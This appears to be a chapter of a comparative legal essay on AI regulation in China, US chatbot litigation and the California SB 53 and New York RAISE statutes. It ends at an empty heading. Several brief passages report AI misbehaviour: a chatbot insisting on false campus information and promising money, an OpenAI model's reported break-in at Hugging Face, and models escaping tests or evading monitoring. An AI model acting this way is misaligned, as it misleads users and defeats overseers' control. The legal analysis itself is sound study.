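1. The company checks whether its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase is vague, and in practice it covers almost any chatbot open to the public.
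2. It tests the training data and the model's answers against the technical standards, and writes a security assessment report.
3. It applies to the provincial office of the CAC. Along with the report, it submits its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials also test the model themselves.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which can run its own tests and ask for changes.
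5. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and issues a filing number, which the company must display.
6. The company files the algorithm through a separate online system, giving its type, its uses and a self-assessment. The formal deadline is ten working days after the service starts, but companies often file earlier. The CAC then has 30 working days to register a complete filing.

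A company that builds on a model already on the list usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full procedure.

Filing a generative AI service with the regulator is much more like applying for a licence than simply notifying it. In June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office announced penalties for providers that had skipped the security assessment or lacked safeguards against illegal content. The office had ordered some services offline, and three companies had put theirs back without approval. Geopolitechs describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of a Chinese regulator penalising domestic AI firms under the generative AI measures.

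### What the technical standards require

Step 2 is fairly precise. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, like the EU's harmonised standards, but a company that wants a filing number has little choice but to follow it.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", a category that ranges from pornography to inciting subversion. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest include commercial misconduct, privacy breaches and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

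The company must sample each possible source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It must then check at least 4,000 items from the full training data by hand, and 96% must pass. To test the model's answers, it must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

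Another test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. It must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer, which include questions about Chinese politics and history. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

These are rules in the strict sense, because an engineer can apply them without needing a lawyer to interpret words like "appropriate". But they mostly cover what a chatbot says, and none of the 31 risks concerns a model that breaks out of a test environment or resists shutdown.

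### Frontier risks in a voluntary framework

China covers those risks mainly in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 first published it in 2024 under the CAC's guidance and has updated it every September since. The 2025 version paired specific risks with technical countermeasures and recommended a national system for assessing AI safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the recommendation but warned that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature, in China and elsewhere.

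TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more direct about frontier AI. Its preface describes models that already show signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will develop beyond human foresight and control. It also warns that AI is automating cyberattacks and increasing their scale. One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control, and an appendix sets out how to manage the risks of AI agents. But the framework also calls innovation the "first priority".

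In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, law professor Wen Yuheng says regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company might therefore follow it for much the same reason a Western developer signs the EU's Code of Practice. But a European developer who ignores the Code still has binding duties on systemic risk under Article 55 of the AI Act, while China has no equivalent provision for frontier models.

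### Courts and the false campus

Chinese courts have more influence on AI law than one would expect in a civil law system. Since December 2011 the Supreme People's Court has published guiding cases, which lower courts "should refer to" in similar disputes. It also publishes typical cases, which carry less formal weight but are much faster to issue. The court's president, Zhang Jun, prefers to convey policy through typical cases because judicial interpretations take longer to write, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*.

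The best-known AI rulings have spread as typical cases. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court publicised a judgment against an app that let users create an AI companion with a celebrity's name and face. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court held that using AI to recreate a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights, in what Newsgd calls China's first case of its kind.

The Hangzhou ruling on the chatbot that gave false information about a campus shows how courts use the agencies' measures. When the user corrected the chatbot, it generated replies insisting that the information was right, promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim. Liang dates the dismissal to January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken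 effect.

According to CTILS, the court first decided that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because AI has no legal personality and cannot make a promise of its own. The court also found that the chatbot was not acting as the company's agent or messenger, and that the user could not reasonably rely on a promise generated in this way.

The court then applied the general rule on fault in article 1165 of the Civil Code. The company did not have to guarantee accurate answers, because the 2023 measures require only effective steps to improve accuracy. The user would have had a much better argument under the April 2023 draft. The company had displayed clear warnings and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court also counted the completed security filing in the company's favour. It found neither fault nor actual harm, so the claim failed, and neither side appealed.

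The weight given to the filing is a little worrying. The technical standards mostly test for prohibited content, so passing them is weak evidence that a chatbot gives safe advice on something like chest pain. But the court called for stricter safeguards in health care, and a later court could easily treat the filing as a minimum there.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court made fault the default test nationwide for liability when AI causes harm. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court's 24-point opinions create no new law but carry considerable practical authority. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent a system is, what risks it poses, and how far the parties could foresee and control them. CADE reports that judges may also grant injunctions against AI-generated content, such as sexual deepfakes, that threatens serious and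 irreversible damage.

The opinions leave a difficult problem for injured users, who must normally prove the company was at fault even though it holds most of the evidence. Zhao describes a power to make developers produce training records, but in connection with copyright claims. The leniency appears deliberate. In its annual report in March, the court said judges had respected a "margin for error" in innovation, according to *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026).

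### Speed and what it costs

China had binding rules on generative AI in force less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin argue in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026) that narrow rules suit a technology whose risks vary so much between industries. The legislature can learn what works from courts, local laws and pilot schemes before it writes anything permanent. Wang (2025) similarly argues for combining local experiments with gradual national standards. A mistake in a short measure is also easier to correct than one in a statute that covers every sector.

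The 2023 revision supports the argument about learning, because the CAC dropped a requirement that companies could not meet. But the promised consolidation has been slow. The generative AI measures are still "interim" more than three years later.

Critics worry most about regulators' discretion. A company cannot tell from the phrase "social mobilisation capacity" exactly where its duties begin, and passing the technical tests does not entitle it to a filing number. Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, a company can challenge a particular decision, such as a fine, but cannot ask a court to strike down a departmental rule. It also has little reason to sue an office whose approval it will need for its next model. Supporters can reply that agencies publish drafts and listen to comments. This protects companies reasonably well, but gives less protection to a user who objects to censorship.

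Much of the system's effort goes into content control. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for growth. This criticism is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the labelling rules and the measures on AI companions address harms to ordinary users. It still applies to compensation, where the Supreme People's Court has openly put innovation first.

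The exemption for AI that is not offered to the public matters more for frontier safety. If a Chinese developer's model escaped a test environment before release, the generative AI measures would probably not apply, though general cybersecurity law might. The AI Act has a similar gap, but China's also includes models that a company uses internally for years.

### The general law returns to the agenda

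Supporters of a general AI law say the current mix of rules lacks both coverage and authority. In 2025 Quan Heng, a member of the National People's Congress, proposed a statute with prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk categories, much like the EU's. Quan argued that existing statutes on data and personal information each cover only one element of AI. Zhi and Dai prefer to keep narrow rules for now, but want the legislature eventually to put filing and security assessment into higher-level law. A departmental rule can generally set fines of no more than 100,000 yuan on its own authority, a tiny sum for a large AI company, so regulators must rely on statutes for heavier penalties.

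Security officials have added to the pressure. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

The State Council's work plan for 2026 says it will accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists no AI law among the 14 bills due for submission or the 28 in preparation. (One of the 28 would amend the Product Quality Law, so lawmakers could reopen the question of whether a chatbot is a product.) In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on an "AI Law", as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported.

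The planning agency returned to the subject on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang also promised safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that the agency plans transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision, and that officials will regularly revise outdated rules. Developers would have to do more to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

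Much of this would put the existing method into a statute. The commitment to cover the whole life cycle could change more, because it would let regulators supervise a model during training and internal use, before the company applies to offer it to the public.

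## American lawsuits and the case for standards set by courts

In the United States, much of the argument over AI safety takes place in lawsuits. Parents, widows, shooting survivors and state attorneys general have asked courts to decide how careful an AI company must be, often under doctrines that judges developed for cars, barges and bottled drinks. The leading chatbot cases have not yet produced a finding of liability. Even so, some scholars think deciding cases in court is a better way to make AI law than drafting rules in advance.

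### The argument for deciding case by case

In a 2024 Project Syndicate article, *The Case for Regulating Generative AI Through Common Law*, S. Alex Yang, a business professor in London, and Angela Huyue Zhang, a critic of China's AI rules, warned that the EU AI Act could impede AI development. They suggested that case-by-case adjudication might deal better with the many problems AI raises. One of their concerns was the supply of human-made training data, but their argument extends easily to injuries caused by AI.

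Courts work from events that have already happened. The Commission did not anticipate a teenager falling in love with a chatbot in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, but a judge hearing such a case can read the messages. In the San Francisco stalking case, Bloomberg Government reported that the judge ordered OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers her former boyfriend's chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she sued.

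The two sides in a lawsuit also pay to find the evidence. An agency drafting a rule depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it, but an injured person's lawyer can demand internal emails and safety tests, question engineers under oath, and hire experts to dispute their answers. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that this process may reveal which extra safeguards are feasible for chatbots.

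Courts' mistakes also do less damage than legislatures' mistakes. If a trial judge in Florida misunderstands how a language model works, no other court has to repeat the error, and an appeals court can correct it. When EU legislators set an unrealistic date for the high-risk rules, they had to amend the law for 27 countries.

The last advantage is that courts can raise the standard of care without anyone amending a statute. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey, and working radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A court could likewise hold an AI company responsible for failing to screen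 for suicidal conversations, even if none of its competitors screened for them either.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that courts should keep this flexibility as AI agents become more independent. Under their proposal, when an agent causes harm, judges would examine the goals it was pursuing, what it could predict, and the safeguards its developer had built in. They would use the safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care.

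All of this depends on courts reaching decisions. Someone has to sue, survive the early motions and refuse to settle, and most of the American cases have not got that far.

### What a negligence claim requires

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help write a note. Their claims include negligence, which requires them to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

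A plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care to the person it hurt. This is difficult in suicide cases because American law does not usually make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide. Hospitals are an exception, since they have custody of their patients. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, the mother's lawyers argued that a company's control over its app should create a similar duty, but the judge found no authority for that. She instead accepted an argument based on a 1992 Florida precedent about a man whose trenching machine struck a buried power cable. Under that precedent, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control that risk. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) applied this rule to a company that had released a chatbot while allegedly knowing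 its dangers.

To prove breach, the Raines must show that OpenAI took less than reasonable care. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. If they can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that intervening was impractical.

To prove causation in California, a plaintiff must show that the company's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to turn on this point, and that seems right. Suicide usually has several causes, and a company can point to the others. In *Garcia*, a therapist who didn't know about the chatbot had diagnosed the boy with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Chat logs help because they record the conversation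 word for word, but they cannot show what would have happened without it. Medical cases may be easier, because doctors can testify about whether Scott Winters would have avoided his embolism by seeking care earlier, or whether a tapering schedule for epilepsy medication caused a fatal seizure.

A negligence claim requires damage, meaning a loss that the law recognises. If engineers catch an escaped model before it does any harm, nobody can sue for negligence, however careless the company was.

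AI agents complicate duty and causation. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing unlawful, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. This is a serious problem for copyright claims that depend on what someone knew or chose, but probably a smaller one for negligence, where the developer need only have foreseen the general kind of harm. A company whose test models have already escaped once would struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

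### Putting numbers on reasonable care

Judges and economists often explain breach with a formula from another of Hand's cases, *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

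B < P × L

Suppose a chatbot company could spend $4 million a year on software that detects suicidal conversations and staff who respond to them. Suppose also that this safeguard would prevent an average of one death across 50 million conversations a year. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, somewhat below the figures US agencies use, the company could spend $4 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. A court could find it careless not to. The same would be true if the safeguard prevented an average of more than 0.4 deaths a year.

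Suppose the company could also upgrade the safeguard for another $6 million, preventing a further 0.2 expected deaths. The upgrade would avoid just $2 million of losses, so the formula requires only the basic safeguard, even though the two together would cost $10 million and avoid $12 million of losses.

The burden also includes what users lose. If the basic software kept interrupting novelists and grieving relatives, and they valued the lost conversations at $7 million, the burden would be $11 million and the company could reasonably leave the software out. OpenAI and its competitors would probably fight hardest over the value of those conversations, because no financial record shows it.

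Jurors seldom see the formula that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. A judge normally asks them what a reasonably careful company would have done. They must also assess the risk as it looked before the accident, though a company that never measured an obvious risk cannot use its ignorance as a defense. A regulator with the same figures for cost and risk could reach the same answer in advance. The main argument for courts is that two opponents in a lawsuit over a real death will produce better figures than a regulator would have.

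### Defective designs and missing warnings

Most of the chatbot cases also include strict product liability claims. California has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the consumer expectations test if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the other test, the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second test resembles the Hand formula with the burden of proof reversed, which matters a lot when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

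According to Ayanian, the Raines rely on consumer expectations. The families in the coordinated California cases object to particular features of ChatGPT. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), published with their petition, lists these features as human-like mannerisms, flattery, constant availability and a memory that stores intimate details.

National Law Review suggests that an injured person may struggle to identify a safer design, because no programmer wrote the sentence that caused the harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But people at OpenAI did decide whether ChatGPT should remember its users, and most of the claims challenge those decisions. Amodei's admission might even hurt a company that had to prove its design was worth the risk.

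A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The injured person must show that a warning would have made a difference. In *Garcia*, the defendants objected that the mother had not described any habit of reading warnings or using parental controls. The judge found no authority requiring her to. She had said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. That was enough at this stage, though she would have had to prove it at trial.

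Ayanian doubts that courts will accept a chatbot as a product, because they have typically treated software as a service. The precedent cited is a 1984 case about sales tax on software delivered on punch cards, which seems a weak guide to ChatGPT. The social media cases are closer precedents, but they conflict. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product claims continue.

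### *Garcia* and the question of speech

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in 2024, after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued. The May 2025 ruling decided only whether she had described a valid claim, so the judge had to assume that all her allegations were true. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that the court could not consider evidence of anything Google did to correct the problems its employees had raised in 2021.

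On that basis Garcia could pursue negligence, product liability, failure to warn and a consumer protection claim about chatbots that posed as real people. The judge rejected Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. To decide whether the app was a product, the judge drew on an earlier case about whether Lyft's app had distracted a driver who hit someone.

The judge also kept Google in the case, although it did not run the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and specialised computing services. The judge held that this could make Google liable, like a company that makes a defective part and helps build it into someone else's machine. Frontier developers that sell access to their models have good reason to worry about that part of the ruling.

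Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The company argued that its chatbots' output is speech and that users have a right to receive it. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but asked why words strung together by a language model count as expression. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves content moderation to such a model. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at this stage.

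Free-speech advocates objected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the American civil liberties group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) treats damages, like regulation, as a possible threat to free speech. This is a fair objection to presenting lawsuits as a light-touch alternative to regulation, because a large enough verdict could make every developer remove the same kinds of conversation without a vote in any legislature.

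Speech can still be unlawful. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks notes that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves. Courts can also avoid much of the free speech problem by focusing on design, since a requirement to check users' ages, for example, does not depend on what the chatbot says.

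Companies may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that protects online platforms from many claims over content their users post. Social media companies have used it successfully. It fits chatbots badly because the company's own model generates the reply, but a developer can argue that the model only rearranges other people's words.

An appeal could have settled some of this, but a defendant in an American federal court cannot automatically appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, and in July 2025 the judge declined to allow an early appeal. On 7 January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants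 also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

Settlements are the most serious practical weakness in the case for court-made standards. A company that fears a bad precedent can pay to avoid one, and a grieving family has strong reasons to accept. The best-known American case ended in a private settlement. Other courts can still cite the May 2025 ruling in that case, but no appeals court reviewed it and no jury heard the evidence. By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court, in a civil law country, has taken a chatbot case to final judgment and published its reasoning on the standard of care.

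### The coordinated cases in California

The next opportunity for a ruling is in San Francisco, where a judge combined twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into one proceeding on 3 February 2026, called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The cases remain separate, but one judge manages them and can decide their common questions together.

Seven claimants asked for this, and OpenAI supported them. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a murdered woman, objected. The order does not give their reasons, but delay was probably one. Their cases had to stop until the court system assigned a judge to the combined proceeding, and the order barred further argument in the meantime about whether their claims were valid.

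The petition covered eight of the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five wrongful death claims among them, two involving minors. In four of the eight, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a protective statute. The petition cited a "paucity of appellate authority", meaning that hardly any higher court had ruled on harm caused by chatbots.

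The order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it is defective or whether it caused anyone's death, and at the start of December the families were still waiting for a ruling on liability. Even a clear ruling from the judge would not set a precedent. San Diego Superior Court's *Tentative Ruling* (2023), in a case against Uber, quotes the California rule that a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value". But the order sends appeals to one division of the state's Court of Appeal, and if that court publishes a decision, trial judges throughout California must follow it. The San Francisco cases are therefore more likely to produce precedent than *Garcia* was.

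Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in October, which it expects to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to KQED, his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that these philosophical conversations convinced him that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law says he had no history of mental illness, which would make causation easier to prove. But product liability may be harder to establish, because the alleged harm came from ideas, and the court in *Garcia* excluded ideas from its definition of a product. His lawyers will probably argue that the defect was letting a child have those conversations at all.

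The Habibs live in Lebanon, and the woman with epilepsy was a Chinese national, according to Law360. Both families have sued in California. If California courts set a standard of care, some of the people who benefit will live under quite different legal systems.

### When the victim is not the user

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. The estates' lawyers say ChatGPT had spent months confirming his belief that people were spying on him. First County Bank sued on behalf of Adams's estate in state court, and the administrator of Soelberg's estate sued in federal court.

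OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the second case or pause it until the first was over. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The legal question was whether the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, and Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that it would. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

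Seeborg's reasons still give some indication of how courts might treat the merits. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he distinguished a design that encourages violence towards others from one that encourages self-harm. OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other, which would affect its duty to warn. Supporters of common law would hope for such careful reasoning about real facts, but it also means that two courts could read the same conversations and reach different results.

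The Florida State University shooting of April 2025 raises a harder question about duty. The widow of a man who died there says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate lawsuit (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

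OpenAI's argument would be weaker in the cases about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families there filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April 2026. They allege that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" before the shooting and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their lawyers can cite *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens to kill. OpenAI can answer that it is not a therapist and has hundreds of millions of users. A court could reasonably dismiss the Florida case and let the Canadian families continue, because the company allegedly knew more about the Tumbler Ridge shooter than about the Florida one. A statute could make the same distinction in advance only if its drafters had thought of it.

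### Agencies that proceed case by case

American regulators often make law in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which Congress wrote in general terms in 1938. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test is close to the Hand formula, except that the FTC can act before anyone is hurt.

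The FTC investigates a company and then sues or settles. It publishes its settlements, and lawyers study them for clues about what it will tolerate. Publication partly answers the complaint about secret agreements, although a settlement binds only the company that signs it and no judge has tested the FTC's theory. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena only demands evidence, so the inquiry has not yet established what other companies must do.

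The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of claiming to be safer than it was. Bernard and Hendrix list some of the evidence, including an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and an app rating that presented ChatGPT as suitable for children of 12 or 13. In a deception claim, the states do not have to prove what reasonable care requires if they can show that OpenAI broke a promise. But a company can reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less.

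Florida had filed a similar case in June, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts may therefore consider much the same claims under nine different statutes. If one of them makes a mistake, the others can avoid it, but OpenAI may have to satisfy all nine in the meantime.

The private cases are narrower. Nearly all begin with one person talking to one chatbot, even when the victims are bystanders, and they offer little guidance on models that break into computer systems. A company whose servers an agent had hacked would also struggle to win negligence damages, because common law courts usually refuse them for purely financial loss. The states may have an easier route, because their consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek a court order without proving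 that anyone lost money. The states' lawsuits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A county court in Iowa could therefore end up deciding what a developer must do before it tests an agent.

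## Broad statutory duties in California, New York, Congress and Britain

Courts usually judge what a developer has already done, and a detailed statute may be out of date before it takes effect. Many lawmakers in common-law jurisdictions want a middle course, in which the legislature sets a broad duty, each company writes its own plan for meeting it, and a regulator or court judges the result.

### The argument for leaving the content open

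Developers know far more about their models than legislators do, so it makes sense for them to design the precautions. They also have commercial reasons to skimp on safety, so somebody else needs the power to object. Like negligence, a statutory duty of "reasonable" care can become stricter as safety techniques improve. But it can also apply before anyone suffers harm, and a public authority can enforce it without waiting for a victim to sue.

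Britain has regulated workplaces in this way for half a century. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to write a safety policy. Courts have interpreted the phrase to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A company need not spend $6 million to avoid $2 million of expected harm under the Hand formula, but it might have to under the British test, because a cost three times the expected harm isn't obviously grossly disproportionate.

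Britain goes further for some of its most dangerous sites. In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Since the 1990s, operators of offshore installations in British waters have had to write a "safety case", a documented argument that an installation is safe enough to run, and they cannot run it until the regulator accepts the safety case. Some AI safety researchers want frontier developers to write safety cases too. California and New York make developers write plans, but the plans don't need an official's approval.

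### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a broad duty on developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53, which became law in September 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

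New York retreated in much the same way. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it on 19 December, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the whole text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removing the prohibition and adopting wording close to California's.

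Both legislatures still mention developers "taking due care", but only in their statements of purpose. The binding duties are to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. The table compares the RAISE Act with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
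| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models with some connection to New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt |
| Published safety plan | Describes how a large developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
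| Published report on each new model | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | The same |
| Confidential reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the large developer sets | Every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
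| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who may sue | The attorney general; employees may sue over retaliation | The attorney general; the Act creates no private right to sue |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and share the regulator's costs |

The statutes cover only very large harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The deaths in the San Francisco chatbot cases fall far below this threshold, so both legislatures have left those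 families' claims to the courts.

It is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another definition covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the break-in meets those conditions.

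Any frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a dangerous model but sells nothing would probably not be fined for failing to report one.

The two statutes cover models still inside the company better than the EU AI Act does. They require large developers' plans to address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If a model escapes, the developer therefore cannot rely entirely on the fact that it was not yet on sale.

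### Can a company bind itself?

Critics object that a plan does not bind the company that wrote it. The company chooses which capabilities to test for and which safeguards to use. Neither state sets a maximum acceptable risk or lets an official reject a plan as too weak. A company can change a plan it finds inconvenient, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which nobody has to accept. A company with a demanding plan also takes on more legal risk than a competitor with a vague one.

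Supporters can reply that breaking the plan is punishable. Both statutes require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its plan. If a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, the attorney general can sue without showing that anyone was harmed. A company can also face a penalty for publishing a materially misleading account of what it did, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

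California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a danger. This matters because outsiders will rarely know that a company skipped a test. If one of these employees shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

A published plan may also help plaintiffs in private lawsuits. Neither statute gives injured people a new claim, but both preserve existing ones. In a negligence case, the plaintiff's lawyer could cite the plan to show the jury that the company itself had considered a safeguard necessary and then failed to use it.

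So the plan binds the company, but only to what it chose to promise, and the $1 million penalty is small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. It could be fined up to 600 times as much under the EU AI Act. The EU's rules may also lead companies to write stronger plans in California, because signatories to its Code of Practice must give the AI Office a similar safety framework, and a company would look foolish publishing a much weaker one in California.

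### What Congress is considering

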